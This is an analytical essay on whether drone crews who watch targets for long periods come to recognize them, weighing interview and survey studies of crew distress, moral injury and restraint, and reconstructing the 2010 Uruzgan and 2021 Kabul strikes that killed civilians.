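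Lee told Brookman-Byrne that on his first day with one RAF squadron he received a key card that let him go everywhere unsupervised. But the RAF and the Ministry of Defence had to approve the research, and the interviewees knew that. Lee is a former RAF chaplain who calls himself a "cautious advocate" of armed drones within legal and ethical limits. Serving crew members may have trusted him more than they would a journalist, but they may also have been less willing to tell him that a strike was wrong.

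No one told Lee that they regretted a particular strike. He thinks this may be because RAF pilots can refuse to take a shot, and crews can steer a missile away in flight if a civilian walks into the blast area. That would make recognition more useful in an RAF crew than in one whose superiors make all the decisions. Serving personnel might also be reluctant to admit regret to an officially approved visitor. The spouses provided some check on what crews said. Only a handful of crew members claimed that the work had not affected them, and the spouses of two of them laughed at the claim. But a wife who sees her husband come home exhausted and irritable has no way of knowing what he thought about the man on the screen before he fired.

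### American diaries and interviews

Diaries avoid some of the problems of hindsight. Rauch and Ansari, in *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, studied 43 current and former workers in the U.S. Air Force drone programme, including pilots, operators, technicians and support staff. All had kept private diaries for between six months and 12 years. The Air Force had not asked for the diaries and could not read them. Rauch and Ansari interviewed every diarist, and one of them also spent time at an American base. They found participants through referrals, beginning with people they had met at a military base in South Asia.

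Rauch and Ansari use the term "distanciated intimacy" for the closeness workers felt to people they watched from thousands of miles away. One diarist who had long followed a family wrote of having "attended" the wedding of its second youngest son. The diarist had also watched the funerals of an aunt and several cousins after an American strike. On quiet night shifts, a sensor operator's crew would fly over a rural part of Afghanistan to check on a flashy local they had nicknamed Kim, after Kim Kardashian, and follow her troubles with boys.

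The crew was fond of Kim, but they partly invented her story, much as Coeckelbergh described. Knowing someone in this way may fall short of recognizing her, and it can also make killing other people easier. Another operator liked to look in on three locals he had named after cartoon characters. He found meaning in the work by thinking of it as protecting good people like them from others who had to be "removed from the world".

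Watching made some participants doubt the identifications. One diarist asked how he could know that the man in front of him was an insurgent, and that the load under the sheet in the man's truck was not something for the harvest. The man was wearing the same clothes as everyone else. Others complained that they did not know how a person had ended up on their target list. A close view of someone's life made these crew members question whether he belonged on the list. A reviewer with only a name and a score might find that harder to do. But the doubts seem to have made crew members lose faith in the programme, and Rauch and Ansari do not report that the doubts got anyone taken off the list.

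The participants coped in four ways. Twenty relied on the military's traditional values, telling themselves that their superiors had more information and that it was not their place to question orders. Seventeen looked for a new meaning in the work, such as sparing American soldiers from combat or honouring friends who had died in Iraq. Seven treated it as a well-paid job with health insurance. These numbers add up to 44, one more than the number of participants, perhaps because one person appears in two groups. The fourth way was to leave the Air Force, which 14 people eventually did: four from each of the first two groups and six from the third.

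The first group does not fit well with the idea that recognition restrains people. One diarist struggled with himself for months before deciding that he should follow orders. He may have fully recognized his targets and still concluded that this should not change what he did. Leaving the programme could affect future strikes, but only slightly. A former operator took some comfort in thinking that there would be fewer killings, "at least for some minutes", until the Air Force found a replacement.

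The diarists wrote at the time, but they may not be typical of drone crews. People who keep diaries are probably more reflective than their colleagues, and those who join a study through friends may share their friends' opinions. Rauch and Ansari also left out details of particular missions to protect the diarists, so nobody can match an entry to the number of days its writer had watched a target. They were studying how technology changes the meaning of work, and much of the unhappiness they recorded had little to do with recognition. For example, some participants felt they were no longer real soldiers, and others found it hard to go straight from a strike to a child's birthday party.

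For his book *On Killing Remotely*, Wayne Phelps, a retired U.S. Marine Corps lieutenant colonel, interviewed hundreds of people who had carried out drone strikes, according to The Intercept's review of the book, *The Psychological Tolls and Moral Hazards of Drone Warfare*. Phelps describes an intelligence analyst in the CIA's drone programme whose team watched a man around the clock for six months. Every day the analyst saw the man walk his children to school. The analyst, also a father, had no doubt that this was a good man, and found it emotionally difficult when the time came to strike.

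In this story, the difficulty comes before the man's death, unlike in many of the most vivid stories about drone crews. Another of Phelps's interviewees, an operator who had followed some targets for four or five days, also described this difficulty. He said that he knew where they lived and what they did, and that he would be making someone's wife a widow. He wished the target could just be some man in a car whom the crew didn't know, and said that "those shots are easy."

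That remark comes closest in these interviews to a direct comparison of long and short watches, because the operator had done both. The cause is still uncertain, since he had also never seen the wife and children of the man in the car. Finding a shot hard did not stop him from taking it. A contractor on another Reaper crew had watched a man play football with his son before a strike far from the family home. He said that he would not do it differently. The crew apparently killed the man without harming his family, and knowing about his home life may have changed no more than that.

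When Phelps asked people about their worst day, many described what they had seen after a strike. One sensor operator said he was haunted by a boy picking up the pieces of his father, rather than by the killing itself. This closely resembles the incident that Blair and House describe and could be the same one. A few terrible events can seem like a common experience when several authors retell them. Later publications, such as the review article *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, also repeat the general claim that long watching creates a bond and makes guilt worse, but this repetition adds no new evidence.

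Phelps wants to make the work psychologically easier. He suggests using more technical language for the people involved, and dividing the job so that the person who watches a target's daily life does not also fire the missile or watch the family grieve. These changes would probably spare some operators a great deal of pain. But with the job divided, whoever fired would know less about the target, and the person who knew him best could only hope that somebody would listen to any doubts. Phelps still warns against fully automated killing, because he thinks war must take a human toll.

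### Close views without a long watch

A close view is sometimes enough to produce a strong reaction. In *The Digital Face of Airpower*, Bolster (2023) recalls flying on an American refuelling aircraft over Iraq in 2016 and seeing two fighters it had refuelled carry out a strike. From that height the explosion was a small, distant fireball, and the crew was delighted. A couple of days later they watched drone footage of the same strike. Men climbed out of the rubble and ran, and further strikes cut several of them down. The aircraft's commander shouted with joy at the footage. Bolster was still proud but now also felt grief and shame, despite not having watched any of these men before the attack.

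Like drone crews, snipers get a magnified view of the people they kill. For *Israeli snipers in the Al-Aqsa intifada*, Bar and Ben-Ari (2005) interviewed 30 snipers who had served during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. The snipers used ways of distancing themselves from their targets but also kept recognizing them as human, although scholars had generally assumed that soldiers must dehumanise an enemy in order to kill him. They found killing both pleasurable and disturbing. The comparison is little help in judging the effect of long observation, because a sniper may fire almost at once or wait for hours. Snipers are also close enough to the fighting to be in danger.

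The pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones in Ukraine are a clearer comparison. An FPV drone is a small aircraft that carries explosives and usually destroys itself when it hits the target. The pilot, who may be only a few kilometres away, steers it using goggles or a screen that shows the view from its nose. The Times' *Inside Ukraine’s deadly drone war* describes one attack in which the camera caught the last second of a Russian soldier's life. He had heard the drone, stood up in his foxhole and grabbed his rifle. The New Republic's *Inside the Lives of Ukraine’s Tired, Determined Drone Pilots* describes an attack on an artillery gun in which the picture cut out before impact and the crew had to guess whether they had hit it. An FPV pilot may therefore see a man up close for a few seconds without having watched him for weeks or seeing his family mourn, although another drone may film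 the result.

Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026), in *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life*, interviewed 39 Ukrainian drone veterans in spring 2026. All had served in the combat area and had left the forces within the previous two years, and 32 had carried out strikes. Some had flown FPV drones, while others had dropped munitions or done reconnaissance. Most veterans said combat had felt entirely real, although the researchers had expected that working through a screen might make it feel less so. Several explained that they shared a radio channel with the infantry and could hear screams and news of casualties.

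Crews can feel that a battle is real without recognizing the person they are about to kill. The voices on the radio were Ukrainian, which fits Gregory's point that crews feel closest to their own side. Most of the veterans did not name striking the enemy as a main difficulty of the job, and some felt joy or even euphoria afterwards. They often found it hardest to watch Ukrainian soldiers they knew and be unable to help them, or to fly low over bodies to work out which of their friends had died. Lee describes a similar helplessness.

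Some veterans did recognize their targets in the short time available. One found every strike hard because of the constant thought that the same thing could happen to Ukrainian soldiers. Another said that new pilots have "moral ups and downs" when they see someone standing there, but that later it comes down to doing the job. One veteran's anger turned into excitement, when he would not have his coffee until he had killed someone, and then into apathy. Another no longer saw Russian soldiers as people like himself and thought this might be a defence mechanism. It seems that recognition can happen within seconds and then fade after many killings. An operator who kills three or four people in a day, as one veteran described, has little chance to think about any of them.

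The interviewees expressed little distress over killing, but this is weak evidence that recognition was rare. To avoid harming the veterans, Skorokhod and colleagues left out detailed questions about potentially traumatic experiences. The choice of interviewees also matters. The nine top pilots in Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) said that they slept well and saw their hits as necessary defence, but the reporter met them at a competition for drone pilots, which anyone badly damaged by the work would be unlikely to attend. Three Ukrainian servicewomen gave Ward a darker picture in *‘In war you can’t start over’*, describing decisions made in seconds and the emotional weight of what they saw.

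The wars also differ in ways unrelated to how long the crews watched. The Ukrainians were defending their own country against people who were trying to kill them, and some had joined up to avenge a relative or a friend. A veteran who had also served in the infantry said killing with a rifle was far more frightening, because "you see the person, you're shaking". His fear may have made as much difference as seeing the enemy.

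The pilots also saw different things. Lee's and Phelps's interviewees talked mostly about men at home with their wives and children, whereas an FPV pilot is more likely to see a soldier in a trench with a rifle. A longer watch gives a crew more chances to see a target as a father or a husband, so the length of the watch may matter mainly because of what the crew sees. If so, an hour in which a man walks his daughter to school could affect a crew more than a month watching the closed door of his house.

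## Whether longer watching brings stronger reactions

Two American interview studies asked how long crews had watched a particular target, and neither found that a long watch made a difference to their reactions. Crews might be expected to react more strongly to killing someone they have watched for weeks, if watching him that long leads them to recognize him. Lee and Phelps both interviewed people who described something like this. Counts of crews' reactions should show whether such people are typical, but most researchers counted symptoms without asking how long anybody had watched a particular target.

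### How common distress is

The 4.3 per cent figure for PTSD, about 47 people, comes from a 2014 survey led by the Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle of 1,084 drone operators. Campo points out that the survey mixed pilots and sensor operators with support staff such as intelligence officers, and people who had killed with people who had not. In three of the squadrons in Campo's own study, only 50, 42 and 64 per cent of the pilots had fired a weapon in combat. A rate for the whole workforce is therefore weak evidence of how killing affects someone, and even weaker evidence of how killing after a long watch affects them.

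Other estimates are similar or lower. Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, in *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, put the share of American drone pilots who meet the symptom criteria for PTSD at 4 to 6 per cent, although earlier research had found about 1 per cent or less. They give a range of 4 to 18 per cent for troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan. *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) reports that only about 1 per cent of drone operators have PTSD in their medical records. This figure may be lower because some operators hide their symptoms from doctors who could stop them flying, or because the questionnaires catch people whom a doctor would not diagnose.

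Otto and Webber found that about one in 12 drone pilots received a first mental health diagnosis, Hijazi and colleagues report. The rate was much the same among pilots of crewed aircraft and higher in the Air Force as a whole. Kieffer and Stahlman, whose study ran from 2003 to 2019, also found that both groups of pilots had lower risks than people in other Air Force jobs. Similar rates can still have different causes, since a pilot over Iraq may fear being shot down, while a drone pilot may be worn out by night shifts.

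In two earlier surveys by Chappelle's team, operators mostly blamed their distress on working conditions, including long hours, boredom and staff shortages, and did not rate combat as a main cause. The researchers warned that some individuals probably did find strikes highly stressful. Working long hours is also different from watching people for a long time, since a crew can spend a whole tiring shift over an empty road.

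The same problem affects a study of Israeli operators. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports questionnaire results from 41 operators, some still in training. Average scores for depression and anxiety were below the clinical thresholds, and the researchers found no clinical PTSD. But operators with more than 36 months in the job had an average depression score of 5.69, against 2.58 for newer operators, on a scale that runs to 63. The longer-serving operators also scored higher for stress, although only eight of the newer operators answered those questions. Gal and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect burnout over a career rather than exposure to combat scenes. In any case, time in the job doesn't measure how long an operator watches any one person.

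Norrholm and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Bufford and colleagues, who divided a large sample of drone personnel into distressed and healthy groups. The distressed group had more PTSD symptoms, more medical complaints, and a larger share of imagery analysts and of pilots who carried out strikes. Imagery analysts might be distressed because they spend their working lives watching people on video, or because they study the pictures from many strikes and so may see more deaths than anyone else.

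*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review published in August 2026, gives an 8.2 per cent rate of PTSD among U.S. Army drone operators within 24 months. Norrholm and colleagues give the same percentage for operators who received any mental health diagnosis in their first two years, a much broader category. The two figures probably come from the same study, in which case the newer review greatly overstates the rate of PTSD. The review also cites preliminary evidence that operators who carry out strikes have more moral distress and burnout than those who only do surveillance, though their rates of PTSD may be no higher. If so, killing affects operators more than watching does, but the comparison does not show what happens when an operator watches and then kills the same person.

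### A direct measure of moral injury

These researchers all measured PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout or general distress, not moral injury. In 2017, Hijazi and colleagues thought drone operators might be at higher risk of moral injury because they see the results of their strikes and cannot justify the strikes by any danger to themselves. They also thought operators who believed that drones were precise and saved soldiers' lives might be at lower risk. They had almost no data at the time to decide between these possibilities.

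In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) tried to measure moral injury directly. About 375 active-duty remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) personnel completed a nine-item questionnaire, the Moral Injury Events Scale. The researchers sorted the answers into seeing wrongs, doing wrong oneself, and betrayal. They also asked how often each person had experienced 16 kinds of remote combat event, grouped under headings such as enemy forces, friendly forces, noncombatants, weapons and responsibility.

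Events that involved noncombatants, or that left people feeling responsible, had the strongest links with moral injury. The links were especially strong for wrongs that people had witnessed. Exposure to combat events mattered about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders. Good support from leaders was linked mainly to a weaker sense of betrayal.

These findings came from 128 analyses, one for each combination of event, type of support and type of moral injury. Colon Rivera and colleagues compared the share of significant results with the 5 per cent expected by chance. This is a rough check, because the same people supplied all the answers and many of the questions overlap. The questionnaire also covers troubling events more than lasting harm, so a high score is not quite the same as moral injury. The researchers gave no figure for how many drone personnel have moral injury, and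 noted that those with the worst experiences may already have left.

None of the categories covered how long a crew had watched. The results fit the idea that harm to bystanders troubles crews most, but they can't show whether a crew that has followed a man for a month suffers more after killing him than a crew that found him an hour earlier.

### Campo's interviews with 111 crew members

Campo came closer to an answer by interviewing only people who had killed. The 111 pilots and sensor operators came from 13 squadrons, and interviews averaged about 50 minutes. Campo asked what they had felt after their first strike, how long the feeling had lasted, and whether it had disrupted their work or private life. Campo also asked about other strikes that had stayed with them, but did not diagnose PTSD or measure moral injury.

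Eighty-two people (74 per cent) remembered an emotional reaction to their first strike. Sixty-three described a positive reaction, such as pride or excitement, 36 (32 per cent) described a negative one, and some described both. The negative feelings lasted more than two days for ten people and disrupted life at work or at home for seven.

Campo counted anger and frustration as negative reactions along with sadness, so a negative reaction was not always sympathy for the dead. One crew member felt like a failure because some of the enemy had got away. Another felt bad for the man he had killed and for the man's family, and of the two reactions only this one suggests recognition.

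All but three of the 111 also remembered being physically nervous before or during their first strike. Some had shaking hands or could hardly speak. Unlike distress over the aftermath, these reactions came early enough to affect the decision. One person connected the nervousness with the victim, saying that after perhaps a thousand practice shots the crew was now "actually going to kill someone". But anyone doing a difficult task for the first time may shake, and Campo's figures do not separate fear of killing from fear of missing.

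Campo then compared first strikes with strikes in which something went wrong or nearly did, and with strikes supporting troops in danger. Collateral damage here means unintended damage to property, and the last two rows include near misses.

| Type of strike | Any emotional reaction | Negative reaction | Odds ratio for a negative reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike | 71.6% | 27.9% | Baseline |
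| Friendly forces in danger | 89.5% | 52.6% | 3.0 |
| Near or actual collateral damage | 77.8% | 66.7% | 4.1 |
| Near or actual unintended casualties | 81.8% | 72.7% | 7.2 |

The first row is slightly lower than the figures above because Campo removed first strikes that also belonged in one of the other rows.

The odds ratios make the differences look larger than the percentages do. The odds of a negative reaction are the share of people who had one divided by the share who did not. For a first strike they are 27.9 divided by 72.1, or about 0.39, and for unintended casualties they are 72.7 divided by 27.3, or about 2.66. The second is 6.9 times the first, close to Campo's 7.2. Campo describes this as being 7.2 times more likely to react badly, but the percentage is only 2.6 times as high. For collateral damage, the percentages give an odds ratio of about 5.2 rather than 4.1, so these numbers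 are best read as approximate.

The groups were also small. Campo withheld the number of events for security reasons, but 72.7 and 81.8 per cent match 8 and 9 out of 11. If there were 11 events, one different answer would have moved the result by nine percentage points. The differences in negative reactions were still statistically significant, and they agree with Colon Rivera and colleagues' findings about noncombatants.

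Campo had expected that long tracking might make crews feel closer to their targets. He asked everyone who had tracked a target for more than a day whether they had developed a deep personal knowledge of the target or an intimate connection. All of them denied a personal connection, and none recalled a particular emotional, social or mental response to killing someone after a long watch. Campo concluded that tracking time made no appreciable difference.

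Some crew members had carried out strikes with high-definition video, which has 720 lines instead of 480, and none reported reacting differently. Campo therefore found no effect of picture quality or observation time, the two factors in Blair and House's theory. However, the older pictures were already clear, and the comments Campo quotes about the new ones are mostly about gore. Reactions to seeing dead bodies more clearly are weak evidence about whether a clearer view of a living man makes him seem more of a person.

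### Interviews with 74 crew members

Chappelle's team later put similar questions to 74 Predator and Reaper crew members. They looked for links between negative reactions and possible causes including age, family, years in the job, earlier deployments, number of strikes, type of video and target familiarity (whether the crew had tracked the target for an extended period). Only two factors raised the risk, witnessing civilian casualties (relative risk 1.91) and witnessing damage to property or other nonhuman collateral damage (1.94).

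A relative risk of 1.91 means that negative reactions were nearly twice as common among those who had seen civilian casualties as among those who had not. It compares percentages rather than odds, so the comparable figure from Campo's study is the 2.6 above, not the odds ratio of 7.2. The two results are fairly close, although Campo also counted near misses and used first strikes as the baseline.

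With only 74 people, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for civilian casualties runs from 1.11 to 3.26, so the true increase could be slight or more than threefold. If the estimate for target familiarity was about as precise, it would have had to be roughly 1.7 or higher to be significant. The researchers could easily have missed an effect if long watching made bad reactions 50 per cent more common.

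Neither of these studies found an effect, but their samples may overlap, so it is safer to treat the second as partial support for the first than as an independent result. Both teams interviewed American Predator and Reaper crews, a community of 2,597 people when Campo did the research, and both asked about target familiarity, type of video and collateral damage. Campo's interviews were anonymous, which would make it hard to check whether anyone took part twice. The studies had different numbers of participants, but one group could still include people from the other.

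### How much weight the null result can bear

Campo withheld the data that would matter most. Again for security reasons, the report does not give the number of targets that crews had tracked for a long time or how long they had tracked them, so an "extended" watch could have meant two days or two months. It also does not give the number of people who had killed someone after such a watch, or percentages for them like those in the table.

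In the same study, 12 of the 27 pilots who had previously flown transport or reconnaissance aircraft reacted negatively to their first strike, compared with 1 of the 10 who had flown fighters or bombers. This gap, 44 per cent against 10, was not statistically significant because so few of the pilots came from fighters and bombers. The study could have missed a large effect of long watching in the same way.

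The type of mission may also have hidden an effect of watching time. Crews who watch a man for weeks are often hunting a known individual and can usually choose when to strike. Crews who fire after a few minutes are more often helping soldiers under attack, and those strikes brought emotional reactions in 89.5 per cent of cases. If long watching and seeing troops in danger both upset crews, a simple comparison of long and short watches might find no difference. Researchers would have to compare long and short watches within the same type of mission to separate the two effects.

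Crew members may have been reluctant to admit to a bond with someone they had killed. Campo, the interviewer, was a lieutenant colonel who had flown the same aircraft and commanded a squadron, and many of the sensor operators were young enlisted airmen. The crews' commanders knew about the visits and sometimes scheduled the interviews. Campo took notes by hand, kept no names and told people they could stop at any time, but they were still talking to a senior officer.

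Still, embarrassment can't easily explain the whole result. The same people told Campo about nightmares, tears and visits to the chaplain. Two said they had arranged their flying schedules to avoid killing and had hidden the reason from their superiors. People willing to admit that to an officer could probably have admitted caring about a target. The study may have missed people who left because of distress, but a psychologist at Creech Air Force Base estimated that psychological trauma from combat duties had taken fewer than ten people off flying in four years.

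The wording of the question is probably a bigger problem, because someone can recognize a man as a particular human being without feeling an intimate connection to him. When Campo asked whether the work was like a video game, one crew member answered that he saw people's patterns of life and that "their kids look like my kids". Another was glad to have killed a man who was attacking friendly troops, then began to think about the man's family and whether somebody had forced him to fight. Both could truthfully have said they had no personal connection with a target.

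A patient described by Norrholm and colleagues shows why distress is an awkward measure of the effect of long watching. A Reaper sensor operator, whom they call Tom, had watched a man for several weeks before guiding a missile into his farmhouse. A wounded person ran out carrying a small child who was not moving. Tom later had nightmares, felt guilty and avoided birthday parties and cookouts. His worst memories were of the child's body and the remains in the rubble, not of the man he had watched. In a study like Campo's, he would count as having reacted badly after a long watch, although most of his distress came from the aftermath.

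The other patient, Jane, investigated drone accidents for the Air Force. She repeatedly watched recordings of collisions and unintended deaths and eventually developed PTSD, though she had never followed a target or taken part in a strike. She told her therapist that she could not have PTSD because she had "just watched videos". Two patients who sought treatment cannot show how common such cases are, but Jane's illness shows that video can seriously harm someone who has not spent a long time watching a person before a killing.

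The two interview studies are therefore decent evidence against the broad claim that crews usually become attached to the people they track and suffer as a result, but much weaker evidence about whether crews recognize those people. Lee's pilot described learning a target's routine over several weeks, and his account may be true even if most of his colleagues felt no worse after a long watch than after a short one.

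### Crews who held fire

Campo also asked some of the crew members whether they had ever come close to firing but not fired. Twenty-two described occasions when they had delayed or refused a strike because something "did not feel right" about the situation, the identification of the target or the surrounding area. They looked again, worked out for themselves what was happening, and recommended or demanded something other than an immediate attack. All 22 believed they would almost certainly have caused unintended casualties if they had done as they were told.

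Those 22 people were a fifth of the whole sample, but Campo says they were more than a third of those who answered this question, so at most 65 people answered it. Such incidents were therefore fairly common among people who had killed, but not necessarily common among strikes, because each person may have taken part in many strikes and remembered only one refusal.

Restraint can be better evidence of recognition than distress because it happens before anyone dies and depends less on temperament. A calm person and an anxious one may react very differently to the same death, but if both hold fire, the man on the ground lives either way. A crew that has prepared itself to kill and sleeps well afterwards may still have looked carefully enough to stop a bad strike.

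The reason for holding fire still matters. Most of what Campo reports about the 22 concerns doubts about identification or about who else might be hurt, and neither kind of doubt requires recognition. In these cases, time to look may have saved lives mainly by letting people correct mistakes. That is a strong argument for giving people time, but it differs from the argument about recognition.

Four other crew members had avoided a strike because they were uncomfortable with killing, and four more disliked killing but carried on out of duty or loyalty to their squadron. Their discomfort seems closer to recognition, but they may have objected to killing anyone. One crew member recalled a pilot who announced at the start of a flight that he was "not a shooter", a decision that did not require him to recognize anyone in particular. The crew member refused to fly with him again because he thought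 such pilots endangered troops on the ground.

The accounts of the 22 are also self-flattering, since it is pleasant to remember preventing a disaster. Campo did not check them against other records, although crews could replay recordings of their missions. Such recordings could show whether civilians really were near the target. They could also show how long each crew had watched before somebody objected, which Campo does not report. If most objections came within a few minutes, a short but careful look may be enough to stop many bad strikes. If they came only after hours, when a woman had appeared at the door or a supposed fighter had spent the afternoon mending a roof, the length of the watch would matter a great deal.

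## Strikes that killed civilians after hours of watching

Two well-documented American strikes killed civilians by mistake after hours of watching. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, a Predator crew followed three vehicles full of civilians for about three and a half hours before helicopters attacked them. In Kabul in August 2021, drones followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours before a missile killed him and nine relatives. Campo's 22 crew members believed they had prevented such deaths by looking again, but in Uruzgan the supposed fighters spent half an hour mending a truck and the crew still believed they were Taliban.

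### The convoy in Uruzgan

The travellers left their mountain villages before dawn on 21 February. According to *American High-Tech Weapons Fail to Prevent Tragedy* (Cloud, 2011), they included shopkeepers, students, people seeking medical treatment and families visiting relatives. Many were Hazaras, an ethnic minority whom the Taliban had long treated harshly. The travellers drove together so they could help each other if a vehicle broke down.

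Their route took them towards the village of Khod, where a dozen American special forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan soldiers and police had landed a few hours earlier to look for a bomb factory. Derek Gregory used the US Army's investigation and the crew transcript to reconstruct what followed in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, both from Geographical Imaginations. The Americans had good reason to expect an attack because they were intercepting radio messages that called Taliban fighters together, but they could not tell where most of the messages came from.

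At 4.54 a.m. the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted the vehicles five or six kilometres from the troops. The sergeant who handled the ground force's radio link with aircraft replied that the vehicles were "bad", although nobody had identified a weapon. The gunship's sensors could not show whether there were women or children in the vehicles, so its commander asked for help from a Predator, whose crew at Creech Air Force Base found them at 5.09.

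Published times differ. In *Kill Chain*, Cockburn puts the early exchanges about an hour earlier than Gregory and Cloud do, although the later times agree. Cockburn has the helicopters firing at about 8.45, a little over three and a half hours after the Predator crew first saw the convoy, which fits the army's figure. An introduction by Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, gives more than four hours, which probably includes the aftermath.

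The picture was poor for much of this time. In infrared, people were little more than warm shapes, and the camera usually showed only the leading pickup and part of the next vehicle. The pickup's passengers were all male, and the women and children were in the other two vehicles, so watching the pickup for another hour would not have revealed them.

The crew did see a good deal of what the travellers did, however:

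| Time | What happened | How the Americans interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.24 | Some people stood apart from the group | Lookouts, perhaps guarding a commander |
| 5.41 | People got back into the vehicles, with an apparent scuffle | Possible use of human shields |
| About 6.17 | The travellers stopped to pray | Taliban preparing to do something "nefarious" |
| 7.08 | The convoy had turned west, away from Khod | Either leaving or trying to get round the troops |

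### How the crew discussed weapons and children

At 5.13 the pilot told the sergeant that people were carrying objects the crew could not identify. The pilot had hoped one was a rifle, but the sensor operator thought it might be a warm spot where a man had been sitting. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's investigation, found that the watchers positively identified only three weapons in the whole period and may have counted the same weapon more than once. The pilot first told McHale that the crew had seen long cylindrical objects perhaps 200 times. He then estimated about 30 weapons, before conceding that the video analysts had definitely identified only one or two.

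Even three rifles would have proved little, because many civilians in the country carried one. The crew could also explain away almost any failure to find a gun. The pilot suggested that the men were hiding weapons under their clothes, and when the passengers later got out without visible weapons, the crew supposed they had left their weapons in the vehicles.

The screeners, a team in Florida who analysed the same video and messaged the drone crew, first mentioned a child at 5.36. The sensor operator answered "Bullshit" and asked where the child was. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. Two minutes later the screeners reported two children, and the pilot told the sergeant that there were two "possible" children and a possible rifle.

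The chief screener, a civilian contractor, later changed "children" to "adolescents". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), she had decided that they looked between seven and 13 years old. At about 7.38 the pilot reported 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The sergeant asked whether this meant teenagers or toddlers, and the sensor operator said they were about 12. Within minutes the count fell to one adolescent. The sergeant said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

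Cockburn reports that the helicopter crews, who fired, heard about 21 men and at least three weapons but not about any adolescents or children, so they did not know that anyone's age was in doubt. Some uncertainty about age was reasonable given the quality of the video, but the drone crew treated a possible rifle as a threat and a possible child as a nuisance.

The transcript shows little sign that the crew came to recognize the travellers as individuals. Crew members argued at length about whether one vehicle was a Chevrolet, a Ford or a jeep. Gregory suggests in Geographical Imaginations that the vehicles were clearer and more familiar to them than the people. While the convoy was fording a river, the pilot said he hoped the passengers would drown. At another point, the mission intelligence coordinator remarked that anyone living in Afghanistan had to know how to fix a vehicle. This ordinary,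 almost sympathetic thought had no apparent effect on what he believed about the men he was watching.

The pilot did feel close to the American soldiers, and told McHale that he experienced events "along with the guys on the ground". This fits Gregory's earlier point about loyalty to troops and helps explain why the pilot thought it was cautious to keep treating the convoy as a threat.

### The people who might have stopped the strike

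At 7.10 the screeners wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far from the troops to be going round them. The intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot never passed the screeners' assessment to the ground force, which the screeners could not contact directly. One screener later told McHale that the crew's desire to attack had impaired its judgment.

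A special operations headquarters in Kandahar was also receiving the video. Its three remaining senior officers were asleep for most of the night, and the inexperienced captain on duty saw no reason to wake them. His replacement, who took over at 7.35, noticed that the convoy was moving away and fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan.

Cowan arrived shortly after eight and saw no hostile act or hostile intent in the video. He reasoned that anyone who looked like a child in such a poor picture must be fairly young. He recommended something short of an attack, such as a show of force, although he later gave McHale's team confused answers about whether the threat was imminent. The staff agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

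People who had not been watching did not always judge the situation better. At 8.20 Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the next headquarters up, telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike. He had not looked at a map and thought the vehicles were still approaching Khod. A member of McHale's team later pointed out that the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when first seen and about 15 kilometres from it when the helicopters attacked.

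The captain in Khod did not know about the plan to search the vehicles. He believed they were coming to help surround his soldiers, so he cleared two Kiowa helicopters to fire. He said he had told Kandahar beforehand. The officer on duty there denied this and said his headquarters would have stopped the attack. McHale's team could not settle the matter because the message records available to them ended at 6.50.

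The first missile hit the pickup. Some of the women climbed out of the other vehicles and waved their scarves, and the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw the bright clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The closer view in colour revealed the mistake, but only after the people in the pickup had been hit.

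U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Cockburn also gives 23 dead, including boys aged three and four. The Los Angeles Times' *2 U.S. troops killed by ‘friendly fire’ in Afghanistan* (2011) reports at least 15 men killed. Cockburn writes that the first two missiles killed 15 people immediately, so the lower figure may leave out people who died later.

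McHale blamed the drone crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting and the command posts for failing to analyse what was happening. He praised the captain for waiting, but concluded that "the time bought by that patience was wasted". General Stanley McChrystal, the American and NATO commander, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. The Air Force also investigated and, Cockburn reports, put much of the blame on the special operations command.

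### The white Toyota in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the American evacuation, as many as six Reapers followed a white Toyota Corolla through Kabul, according to Geographical Imaginations (2023). Roque reports in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that a strike cell in Qatar had wrongly identified the driver as a threat. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American nutrition charity.

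Schmitt and Mazzetti (2021) describe an ordinary working day for Ahmadi. He stopped on his way to the office to collect a colleague's computer, and the Americans thought he was visiting an Islamic State hideout. Later he put heavy containers of water for his family in the boot of his car, and the military took them for explosives.

The New York Times' *In US Drone Strike Evidence Suggests No ISIS Bomb* compares video from that day with the wreckage, where reporters found containers identical to those Ahmadi and a colleague had filled. A senior official told the newspaper that the drone team had not known about any water containers, despite following the car for eight hours. Officials also admitted they had known nothing about Ahmadi. A separate Washington Post investigation also cast doubt on the claim that the car was carrying explosives, according to Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021).

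The threat was real, though. The next morning the Islamic State, also using a white Toyota, fired rockets at the airport from a district that Ahmadi had driven through. The watchers may therefore have had useful intelligence but applied it to the wrong car. They did not correct this in eight hours of watching, presumably because a man loading containers into a car looks much the same from above whatever is in them.

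The missile struck at Ahmadi's home. The military at first acknowledged three civilian deaths, but CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists ten. The adults were Ahmadi, his 20-year-old son and a 30-year-old cousin. The seven children were aged 16, ten, seven, six, three, three and two.

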